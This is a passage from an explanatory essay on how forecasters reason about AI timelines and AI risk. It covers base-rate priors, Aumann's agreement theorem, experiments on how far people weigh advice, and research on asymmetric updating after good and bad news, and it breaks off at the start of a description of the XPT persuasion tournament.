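AI research does not divide into separate trials the way a lottery divides into draws. In a discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual explainer published by Epoch AI (2022), one commenter objected that nobody can identify the "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability, and called the resulting prior useless. Davidson's answer is that the trials are a convenience. A forecaster can start from a claim about a longer period, such as a 10% chance in the first 20 years, and work back to the first-year figure, in which case the length of a trial hardly matters.

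He also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In this version, AGI is almost impossible in the early years, but after about fifty years the chance of AGI in the next year is within a factor of two of the simple model's. The estimates are this close only if both versions give the same chance of success over the first century and the forecaster has no idea how many steps remain.

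The method may also predict too many breakthroughs. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, observed that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson included the second class in the table for this reason. If ten such technologies each had a first-year chance of 1/100 and seventy years of failure behind them, the formula would predict a total of 0.56 breakthroughs per decade, or 0.26 if the first-year chance were 1/300. A forecaster who finds even 0.26 too high should choose a lower first-year chance for AGI as well, unless she can explain why AGI is different.

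Davidson's method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, which is its most serious limitation. His imagined forecaster has lived in isolation since 1956 and gets only a yearly report on how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has achieved AGI. The method therefore gives the same answer whether today's systems are nearly as capable as people or nowhere close. Davidson offers the result as a starting point and says that people who trust more direct evidence should rely on it less.

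### Vivid stories and outdated classes

The best argument for starting from a base rate is that it protects people from persuasive stories. Adding details to an account of how AI will transform the world can make it seem more plausible, but each extra step makes the whole account less likely. If a scenario needs five things to happen and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the scenario has about a 33% chance.

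Sceptical stories can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone lists three abilities that AI still lacks, treats them as separate problems, and gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, the figure Laplace's rule gave in 2020. The chance of solving all three is then 0.8%. Davidson points out that this answer would be the same if researchers had started with 1,000 such problems and already solved 997. The calculation treats the problems as unrelated, so the 997 successes do not raise the estimated chance of solving the last three.

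Base rates can mislead when the process behind them changes. One superforecaster who took part in the XPT wrote that many of his colleagues suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He found this understandable, since headlines had overstated progress for 75 years, with AI always about thirty years off. But he believed the industry had gone from overstating its progress to understating it. If he was right, a base rate drawn from those earlier predictions would no longer apply.

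Planners whose projects run late also believe that this time is different. The claim deserves more weight when someone can name what changed and show how it affects the outcome. Davidson's alternative trials do this for the growth in researchers and computing, and they raise his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% or 15%. That is a sizeable revision, but it still leaves AGI unlikely by that date.

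A trend is a base rate whose reference class is the earlier years of the same series, although people who forecast from trends sometimes say that they are rejecting base rates. Davidson cites an OpenAI analysis which found that, over seven years, better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or by half about every 15 months. Someone who expects another halving in the next 15 months is relying on past frequencies as much as someone who counts failed predictions.

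Extrapolating a trend works well when the target is a value of the quantity being tracked, such as a number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters have no agreed target of this kind for AGI. Davidson considered two speculative markers for the computing AGI might need, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). One was the computation in a human brain from birth to age thirty, about 10²⁴ operations, and the other was the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. By 2020 the developers of GPT-3, then the largest language model, had used about a third of the first amount, but the second is 17 orders of magnitude larger than the first. Forecasters who agree about the trend in computing can therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

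### The quarrel over the "outside view"

People often settle these disputes by saying they are taking what Kahneman and Lovallo called the outside view. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once encouraged people to do this more, but he later changed his mind and proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that they stop using the phrase. It had originally meant reference class forecasting, but people had come to use it for much else, including deferring to experts, extrapolating trends, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting claims because they sound weird.

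Evidence for one of these methods doesn't support the others. Flyvbjerg's 258 transport projects are a good reason to check a new railway's budget against old ones, but not to dismiss a prediction about AI because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo recommends naming the method in use, such as "reference class forecasting", "deference" or "intuition". He also notes that the outside view would be far more useful for AGI if the world had seen it arrive many times before.

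One reader who admired the essay still thought it went too far. He considered many of the broader uses legitimate and argued that misuse is a poor reason to drop a distinction that often helped him reach better judgements. This is compatible with much of Kokotajlo's advice, because a person can keep looking for similar cases and also say which cases they are.

In a later online debate about whether to trust superforecasters on AI, one participant argued that a low base rate of extinction from new technology no longer matters once someone understands why AI is more like a new species. Another called this partly circular, because it uses one's own view of AI to dismiss the people who reject that view. The first replied that he wasn't setting base rates aside, and that the main difficulty is choosing the right one. That is a fair description of the problem, but the circularity remains, because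 people choose a base rate using the same beliefs about AI that it is supposed to check. As a compromise, the critic suggested that people argue from their own understanding of AI but act in ways that allow for the outside view being right.

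## How far do people move towards an opposing opinion?

In experiments, people typically move between a quarter and two-fifths of the way towards another person's estimate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general psychology, as it does for base rates. In theory, two forecasters who can't agree on a base rate could still end their disagreement just by telling each other their estimates.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

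In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior (what they believe before getting any information) must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. This means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people start by thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these figures, each can work out what the other saw, so both move to 1/2. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

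The summary is less useful to someone who doesn't know how much evidence is behind it. Suppose one person gets three heads in four tosses and the other gets one head in four. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither can tell whether the other's estimate comes from one toss or several. If the first person knew the other had tossed four times, she should move to 1/2, a weight on advice of 0.5. If she knew the other had tossed only once, she would have a total of three heads and two tails and should move to 4/7, a weight of 0.29. Aumann's result implies that if they keep exchanging revised estimates, they will eventually agree.

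The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. In each, the first person's information leads her to the same probability, *q*₁. The probability of the event across the whole set is an average of her probabilities, so it is also *q*₁. By the same reasoning it equals *q*₂, the second person's probability, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

AI forecasters rarely meet these conditions. If one forecaster would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and another would have given it 1 in 300, they have different priors, and the theorem doesn't require them to agree. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information does, but that is a claim about what priors ought to be. A published forecast also isn't common knowledge if a reader suspects that it isn't sincere.

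Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. He added that Tversky had told him people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. So when two forecasters exchange estimates and neither revises theirs, at least one condition of his theorem has failed, but we can't tell from that alone which one failed or who is at fault.

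### Judge and adviser

Psychologists study the question with what they call the judge-advisor system. The judge is the participant, and the adviser is usually a stranger whose answer the judge sees on a screen. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, gave 30 students fifteen questions about dates, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The experiment went as follows:

1. The student gives her best estimate, say 1905.
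2. After she has answered all fifteen questions, the first one comes back with her own answer and that of "advisor K", say 1830.
3. She gives a final estimate, which can be the same as before.

The computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 earlier answers, and students earned a bonus for accuracy. The average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 50 years compared with the students' 56, so the students had no general reason to favour their own estimates.

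Other early studies found similar shifts. Yaniv reports that people in Harvey and Fischer's 1997 experiment moved 20–30% of the way towards the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) describe the same range as common, citing that experiment and Yaniv and Kleinberger's 2000 study, among others. The meta-analysis of 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, found a higher average of 39%. That may be an overestimate, because studies that found little movement seem to be missing from the literature and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

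A weight of 0.27 on an adviser's opinion is about right for a judge who has seen four tosses of a coin when the adviser has seen one. A single judge can always defend that weight by claiming to be better informed. But judges and advisers in these experiments often come from the same population, in which case the judges can't, on average, be four times as well informed as their advisers.

How far people move also depends on the type of question. When judges knew nothing useful about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices. AI timelines are more like share prices than historical dates, so people without a firm view may move further on AI than the classic experiments suggest.

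### Choosing and averaging

Soll and Larrick (2009) argued that the average weight obscures two habits. On some questions people choose one of the two estimates, usually their own, and on others they average the two. In Yaniv's experiment, only 20% of the 450 final answers were near the midpoint (a weight of 0.4 to 0.6), while 58% were closer to the student's own estimate and 22% were closer to the adviser's.

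*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a recent meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. It separates people who declined advice from those who adopted it and those who compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. People seldom adopted the advice completely. "Compromise" here means giving the advice any weight between 0 and 1, so it includes token shifts as well as true averaging.

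This matters because averaging usually reduces error. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so a guess of 1905 is 36 years too late and a guess of 1830 is 39 years too early. Their average, 1867.5, is off by only 1.5 years. If both guesses are too late, say 1905 and 1889, the errors are 36 and 20 years and the average is off by 28, which is exactly halfway between them. In general, for guesses *a* and *b* and a true value *T*:

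$$\left|\frac{a+b}{2}-T\right| \le \frac{|a-T|+|b-T|}{2}$$

Averaging can't do worse than picking one of the two guesses at random, and it does better whenever the truth lies between them.

If a judge and her adviser are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, always moving halfway towards the adviser's estimate reduces the judge's average error by 29%. Always moving 27% of the way reduces it by 22%, so a modest shift gets most of the benefit. If she instead moves halfway on 54% of questions and ignores the advice on the rest, her average shift is still 27%, but her error falls by only 16%. In Yaniv's experiment, the error fell by 20%.

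Averaging two people's estimates reduces random errors but not any bias they share, such as one from reading the same optimistic reports. If their errors are independent and unbiased, but one person's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's, the more accurate person's estimate is typically better than the average. It then makes sense to use that estimate alone, provided people can tell who is more accurate.

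### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv suggests that people give an adviser's estimate less weight than their own because they know the reasons for their own but not for the adviser's. People who know more can think of more reasons for their answer, which fits his finding that the more accurate half of his students gave advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this by secretly swapping the two opinions. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. On one question, the researchers then showed them an arbitrary number as their own earlier answer and presented their real answer as someone else's. Seventy-six people said they hadn't noticed. If people stick to their estimates because they remember their reasons, these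 participants should have preferred the supposed advice, which was really their own answer. Across four such experiments, participants who missed the swap leaned towards the number they believed was theirs. Time pressure didn't weaken the effect, which suggests they weren't quickly inventing reasons for that number.

These were quick guesses, so people may have had few reasons to remember. But a forecaster who has spent months on a model of AI progress has reasons that a reader of her forecast can't see, and she can justifiably give them some weight.

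Overconfidence is another possible explanation for why people discount advice. People tend to overrate themselves, but according to Trouche and colleagues, Soll and Mannes allowed for this and found that judges still discounted advice. Anchoring, the pull of a number already considered, would also keep people near their first estimate. But its effects usually fade quickly, whereas judges discount advice even after doing several other tasks in between.

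People seem to give an estimate more weight because it is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared people revising their own estimate with people combining the estimates of two others, with the same feedback about past accuracy. People often ignored advice when revising, but averaged when neither estimate was theirs. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel also found that people used others' opinions in a largely unbiased way if they hadn't first formed one of their own. This is a difficulty for AI forecasting, because the people whose revisions are most interesting nearly always have an opinion already.

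Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to discount others' opinions because other people's interests rarely match their own, which makes it safer to distrust anyone who doesn't offer good arguments or show expertise. Their experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Such distrust would be a sensible default for someone reading a forecast by a company that profits from AI, but forecasters who only want to be right would lose useful information by treating each other the same way.

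### Distance, expertise and several advisers

An opposing opinion is often far from a person's own. In a second experiment, Yaniv varied the distance between the advice and the student's own estimate. The more knowledgeable students gave the advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near, 0.27 at an intermediate distance and 0.17 when it was far. The less knowledgeable students showed no clear pattern and gave even distant advice a weight of 0.49.

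People can move further towards advice even as they give it less weight. The advice was on average 24, 50 and 94 years away, so the knowledgeable students moved roughly 8, 14 and 16 years. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, confirmed in six experiments that people move further in absolute terms as the distance grows. They also found that judges gave very near advice little weight, because people tend to keep their estimate when someone almost agrees, but that such advice made judges more confident.

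Giving less weight to advice that is far from one's own estimate can be reasonable. When two estimates are far apart, at least one is badly wrong, and a well-informed judge has grounds to think it is the adviser's. But a judge who is wrongly sure of her estimate will reason the same way.

People give more weight to advice from advisers with more expertise. Harvey and Fischer reported in *Taking advice* (1997) that judges took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and that the amount depended on the size of the difference. In the meta-analysis of 129 datasets, the average weight was 48% for advisers presented as good, 37% for those described neutrally and 32% for those presented as poor. The small gap between the last two suggests that people treat an adviser of unknown quality almost like a poor one. Yaniv and Kleinberger add in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000)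 that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, which could reduce the influence of experts whose published dates for AI advances have passed without the advances happening.

A judge with several advisers should give up most of her own view. If she and four advisers are equally competent and independent, she should give each opinion a fifth of the weight, which means moving 80% of the way to the advisers' average. But according to Schultze and colleagues, Yaniv and Milyavsky found that judges tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. Someone who does this with a panel of experts' AI forecasts will drop the end of the range she disagrees with, and the remaining experts will broadly support her.

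People also discount outlying opinions when they aren't comparing them with their own. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people give less weight to an extreme opinion in a small set seen only once. This protects against large errors, but it also reduces the influence of a dissenter who is right.

### Advice from an AI system

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people in the United States judged ages from photos of faces. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", the way a message comes about. In each of 160 rounds, participants gave the probability that the person in the photo was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

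On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the AI system's recommendation. They moved most when they had been nearly certain and the recommendation contradicted their view, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it matched a view they held confidently. The pattern was similar whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the system was.

Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio predicts a different pattern. If the recommendation triples the odds, it should move someone at 50% up by 25 points, but someone at 5% up by only 9. A model that fits better treats the recommendation as a condition to satisfy. In this model, someone at 10% who sees "More likely Over 21" moves part of the way to the nearest belief that satisfies it, which is about 50%. Someone at 80% already satisfies it and doesn't move. The model describes the average better than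 it describes individuals, as fewer than half of the participants had a clear point beyond which they stopped moving.

The system gave no probability of its own, so these shifts can't be converted into a weight on advice. Many of the "nearly certain" answers may also have been careless and easy to give up, unlike a forecaster's considered view on AI risk.

### Does opposing evidence harden people's views?

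Besides moving too little, people can move away from the opposing opinion, which psychologists call a backfire effect or backlash. This is very rare when people have nothing at stake. In the experiment with faces, 98% of revisions either went towards the recommendation or left the estimate unchanged.

In two studies of political beliefs, people appeared to move away from the opposing view. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one that it doesn't. Both sides said afterwards that they had become more convinced of their original view. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more likely to believe that the weapons had existed.

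Guess and Coppock tested the idea more carefully in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018). They define backlash as opposing information leaving someone further from its conclusion than she would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the information, so Guess and Coppock assigned it at random and compared people who had started with similar views. Lord and his colleagues had shown everyone both studies and asked them to judge how their own views had changed. Those self-reports can't separate the effect of the evidence from a wish to sound firm.

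Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no evidence of backlash, even under conditions that should in theory favour it. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired.

A few people can still move away from an opposing opinion when the average moves towards it, and their response isn't always irrational. Someone who thinks a source is usually wrong should treat its claims as evidence for the opposite. The survey experiments also measured private answers to information from strangers, a much less confrontational setting than the months-long debates about AI in which participants argued with named opponents.

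## How does wanting an outcome change the response to evidence?

People often revise their beliefs more in response to welcome information than to equally strong unwelcome information, a pattern researchers call asymmetric updating. The difference is clearest when the information concerns people's own abilities, their future or a side they have taken. It is weak or missing when they only stand to gain money or would like the world to be a better place. Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern results from their research methods.

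This evidence is also general, but it covers people who hope for a particular answer. In most of the experiments on base rates and advice, hardly anyone had a reason to prefer one answer over another.

### How a wish can influence a judgement

One way people can build the reasonable-looking case that Kunda described is by choosing what to find out and which sources to use. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) found that many participants were averse to learning about their own ability, and that low confidence made people more likely to avoid it. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* describes a study in which people overwhelmingly preferred sources that deliver good news rarely but accurately, and bad news often but imprecisely, which makes the bad news easier to doubt.

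People may check evidence more strictly when they dislike what it shows. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Ditto and Lopez (1992) had students test their saliva for what they believed was an enzyme deficiency. Students who thought the test strip showed they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

Repeating a test is sensible, but repeating it only after an unwelcome result creates a bias. Suppose a test misses an illness 10% of the time. A woman who has the illness accepts a clean result at once, but after a bad result she takes the test again and accepts the second result. Her chance of wrongly concluding that she is healthy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%, even though she reads every result correctly. A forecaster who looks for flaws only in the studies she dislikes biases her conclusions in the same way.

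Selective memory could have a similar effect if people accept unwelcome evidence but later forget it. In the best-known experiment on good and bad news, participants remembered both equally well.

People can also choose a convenient reference class, and AI forecasters have plenty to choose from. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that triples the odds, and she could defend a reference class with a base rate of either 5% or 30%. If she starts from 5% she ends at 14%, and if she starts from 30% she ends at 56%. Her arithmetic is correct in both cases, so any bias is in the choice of class. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found something similar in Pennsylvania pay negotiations. Teachers' unions and school boards disagreed about which other districts were comparable to their own, and the districts the unions chose had higher salaries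 than the ones the boards chose.

### Learning the average risk of a misfortune

Among general experiments, the one in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) most resembles showing a forecaster a base rate. Nineteen people in a brain scanner estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw how often that misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again.

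The researchers counted a statistic as good news if it was lower than the person's own estimate and as bad news if it was higher. In their illustration, someone who puts her risk of cancer at 40% learns that the average is 30% and lowers her estimate to 31%, which closes 9 points of the 10-point gap. Someone who starts at 10% sees the same statistic and raises her estimate only to 14%, which closes 4 points of a 20-point gap.

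Fifteen of the 19 participants revised their estimates further after good news than after bad. For every extra 10 points between the first estimate and the statistic, people revised their estimates by about 7 more points if the news was good and about 3 more if it was bad. Every participant showed some difference of this kind.

Sharot and her colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The asymmetry remained after they controlled for how common each misfortune was, how bad it seemed and how familiar participants were with it. On half the trials they asked for the chance that the misfortune would *not* happen, so a habit of preferring low numbers couldn't explain the result.

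The scans suggested that activity in part of the right frontal lobe tracked the size of unwelcome errors less closely in optimistic people. But Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* argues that such brain data can't be interpreted if the measure of updating is unsound.

### Could unbiased people produce the same pattern?

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that unbiased people could appear to update more on good news than on bad, and called this pattern a statistical artefact. A person's own risk can differ from the average for good reasons. For instance, someone who has never smoked should put her risk of lung cancer below the average, even after learning that the average is different from what she thought.

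Suppose a woman estimates her own risk of an illness at 30% and the average risk at 50%, then learns that the average is 40%. This is good news, because the illness is less common than she believed. But a test that compares the 40% with her own 30% counts it as bad news.

Bayes' rule gives her new estimate. Her own odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the odds for her supposed average are 1, so what she knows about herself has a likelihood ratio of 0.43. The odds for the true average are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying gives:

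$$0.67 \times 0.43 \approx 0.29$$

This is a probability of 22%, so she should lower her estimate by 8 points. If she does, the test will record that she heard bad news and moved 8 points in the wrong direction.

The test can mislead even when it correctly classifies news as good or bad. Suppose two people both have good reason to think their odds of illness are 0.7 times the average. One puts her own risk at 40% and the other at 20%, and both then learn that the average is 30%. Each should now say 23%. The first lowers her estimate by 17 points on good news, and the second raises hers by 3 on bad news, although both started 10 points from the average. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, yet they look strongly optimistic. Their revisions differ because their first estimates imply different beliefs about the average, 49% for the first person and 26% for the second, so the first had much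 more to correct.

Shah and colleagues simulated a group of unbiased people and showed that the group would appear optimistic. They reasoned that this artefact should make people look pessimistic about happy events, and that is what they found. Their five experiments gave no evidence of optimistic updating, and they concluded that nobody yet had a robust test for it.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that researchers in two earlier studies had already asked people to estimate the average. When the news was classified as good or bad using those estimates, few trials changed category and the asymmetry remained. Garrett and Sharot also compared 32 people's updates with the Bayesian calculation that Shah and colleagues recommended. The updates departed further from it after bad news than after good news. This comparison is the strongest part of the reply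 because it addresses both problems above, although the calculation assumes that learning the average doesn't change what people know about how they differ from it.

The reply's comparison of average likelihood ratios is less convincing. The simulated people averaged 0.70 and the real participants 1.12, and the artefact disappears at a ratio of 1. But ratios of 0.5 and 2 represent equal and opposite beliefs and average 1.25, so an average above 1 is compatible with most people thinking they are safer than others. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that their participants' average estimate of their own risk was lower than their estimate for other people.

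The dispute over happy events is about which base rates researchers use. If most of the statistics are low numbers, people have more room to guess far too high than far too low. They then have more to correct when the statistic is lower than their guess, which is good news about a misfortune but bad news about a happy event. Garrett and Sharot gave the base rates from two of Shah's experiments to simulated people who always moved their estimates a random part of the way towards the statistic. All the simulated experiments showed a false bias, and it reversed for happy events as it had in the real data.

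They then ran an experiment on everyday events in the coming month, with base rates centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, the 142 participants moved their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved them by 8.7 and 7.8 points. However, the researchers classified news as good or bad by comparing it with participants' own estimates, so the experiment has the same problem as the example of the woman who thought the average was 50%.

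Later results are also mixed. In *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, Marks and Baines (2017) used half of Shah's events, made the gaps between estimates and statistics more even, and found optimistic updating among 51 people. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, which Shah co-wrote, reports that people without depression moved their estimates for misfortunes 12.5 points on good news and 8.0 on bad, but moved their estimates for happy events 7.8 points on both. If the method alone caused the asymmetry for misfortunes, it should also appear for neutral events. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that it did, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* describes a failed attempt to replicate their result.

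The artefact is real, so a simple comparison of responses to good and bad news is unreliable. It probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry for misfortunes, because the asymmetry persists in studies that account for people's beliefs about the average risk. The evidence for an asymmetry with happy events is much weaker.

### When researchers know how strong the evidence is

Economists avoid some of these difficulties by paying participants for accurate answers and giving them evidence of known strength. Möbius and colleagues had 656 undergraduates take an IQ test and then gave them feedback about their rank that was only sometimes right. Because the researchers controlled how often the feedback was right, they could calculate how much students should revise their beliefs. Students revised too little after both kinds of feedback, and they revised less after negative feedback than after positive.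 Both errors were much smaller in a control experiment unrelated to the students' own ability.

An asymmetry like this can build up. Suppose each piece of feedback is right three times in four, so the correct likelihood ratio is 3 for good news and 1/3 for bad. A student applies 80% of the correct change in log-odds to good news but only 50% to bad. If she starts at even odds and gets ten pieces of each, they should cancel out and leave her at 50%. Instead her odds become:

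$$3^{10 \times (0.8 - 0.5)} = 3^3 = 27$$

That is a probability of 96%, compared with 58% after one piece of each. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a bias too small to notice in a single revision could matter to someone who follows a subject for years.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people feedback about their intelligence and beauty. When the news was good, participants revised their beliefs in a way that was close to Bayes' rule. When it was bad, they largely ignored how strong it was, responded less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral control, participants responded no differently to upward and downward feedback.

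The economist Alexander Coutts compared questions that touched people's egos, questions on which they stood to gain money and questions where neither answer was better news. He found conservative and asymmetric updating to the same degree in all three. Wishful thinking can't explain asymmetric updating on questions people don't care about, so researchers who have no neutral control may wrongly attribute asymmetry to it. Coutts's results don't explain why Möbius, Eil and their colleagues did find a difference between their main experiments and their controls.

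A financial stake alone seems to have little effect on how people respond to evidence. In the *Belief updating* experiment, participants learned the starting probabilities of two possible states and then received a series of imperfect signals. Sometimes both states paid the same and sometimes one paid more, so the researchers could compare beliefs when only the reward differed. They found no asymmetry between responses to favorable and unfavorable signals. People who own shares in an AI company may respond differently, since they may have far more at stake than a laboratory payment and may also identify with the company.

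Political loyalty has a clearer effect. *The Fake News Effect* reports that people trusted messages more when they suited their politics. This happened on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The paper's test of trust rules out earlier beliefs as an explanation.

### Litigants and policy professionals

In experiments on legal disputes, researchers gave people a stake in the outcome by randomly assigning them to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a case about a road accident. Both sides received the same documents and predicted how much a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did. The groups differed only by chance in knowledge and temperament, so the role itself must have caused the gap.

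Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the evidence and is an important cause of failed negotiations. In one version of the experiment, participants' predictions were much closer together when they learned their side only after reading the documents. Little and Nunnari's ballot experiment had a similar result. People seem to read evidence differently once they know what they need it to prove. But the litigants were role-playing for about an hour, and they also had to negotiate, which may have encouraged them to think like advocates.

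Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people who use evidence in their work. The participants were government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, most of them surveyed at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. They estimated how much hypothetical cash payments or school meals would raise school enrolment, and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw two study results, one of which was randomly set to be 2 percentage points better or worse than their own average estimate.

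Vivalt and Coville measured the response the same way as the weight on advice. After they removed extreme answers, the weight was about 0.17 higher for good news. When they kept only weights between 0 and 1, the difference was about 0.08 and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of the answers were in that range, so the measure is noisy.

The median participant's bias had the same effect as improving the studies' results by 0.23 percentage points. Participants also paid too little attention to how precise each study was. In a simulation that included both errors, someone who had read six studies would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 points, when the correct estimate was 4.1.

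Before seeing any results, policymakers expected larger benefits than researchers and were more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes. Yet Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the two professions, or between them and ordinary online workers. People very familiar with the research responded no less asymmetrically. The median imaginary improvement was 0.52 points for policymakers and 0.18 for researchers, so the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

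The online workers' median was 0.29. They had no career in development to protect, so professional stakes probably did not produce the bias. Participants may simply have found a disappointing result less plausible, since few thought such programmes could reduce enrolment. The researchers did not pay more for accuracy because they feared officials would worry about giving a wrong answer.

### How strong and how general is the asymmetry?

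Most AI milestones are events in the wider world, so it matters whether the asymmetry between good and bad news extends beyond people's own lives. *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014) found that the asymmetry was robust when people estimated their own risks, but that their earlier beliefs could account for it when they estimated how common the same misfortunes were in the population. For most people, a forecast that AI will automate translation is about the population, but for a translator it is also about her own future.

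*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* examined news that makes people feel better or worse about the world but has little to do with them, such as changes in childhood cancer deaths. People did not overly trust the good news. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, by Kube, Huhn and Menzel, found that people revised their beliefs slightly more in response to encouraging forecasts than to alarming ones, but the difference did not appear in a second, smaller sample.

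Groups can also differ in which news they welcome. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* summarises an experiment in which people who strongly believed in manmade climate change revised their beliefs much more after unexpectedly bad news about warming than after unexpectedly good news. They presumably didn't want a hotter planet, but they may have wanted confirmation that they were right to worry, or they may have had reasons to find the alarming forecast more credible. This makes motivated reasoning about AI risk hard to detect, because a forecaster who has warned of catastrophe for years could have a motive to resist good news.

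Intelligence doesn't reliably protect against the bias. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were generally better at judging news, even when the correct answer contradicted their position. But on some topics, they showed more motivated judgement. Complex topics also produced more motivated judgement than simple ones. Partisans don't always dismiss unwelcome sources. *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media* describes an experiment that labelled the same kinds of news excerpt as CNN, Fox News or neither, and found that Democrats and Republicans did not judge the excerpts by the label alone.

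Some apparent wishful thinking may have a simpler cause. *Motivated beliefs may root in biased reinforcement learning* (Paris School of Economics, 2024) proposes that over-optimism could come from the basic way people learn from rewards, as well as from refusing to accept bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds widespread conservatism, which slows belief revision whether or not people like the evidence.

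People probably respond somewhat more to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence in some settings, and equally to both in others. For unpleasant events in their own lives, people without depression moved between four and five points further on good news than on bad, both in Garrett and Sharot's experiment on everyday events and in the study of depression that Shah co-wrote. Some of that gap may be an artefact. Role and political loyalty have the best experimental support as causes of bias, because researchers assigned roles at random and removed the influence of earlier beliefs when testing political loyalty. The evidence gives little reason to expect a forecaster to underestimate AI risk merely because she hopes AI will turn out well, but more reason to look for bias when an AI forecast threatens her own future or the side she has publicly taken.

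## What happened when AI specialists and superforecasters tried to persuade each other?

AI specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's minds. In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which people with opposing views on AI risk argued for months. They had far more time and heard far fuller arguments than laboratory subjects who are shown a stranger's estimate. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was still about eight times the superforecasters'. In 2023, when participants were chosen because they disagreed, the final medians differed by a factor of more than 150.

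### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts had varied backgrounds because the questions also covered nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Some were well-published AI researchers, some were graduate students who knew synthetic biology, and some studied existential risk at think tanks.

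Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science is dangerous. He describes four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
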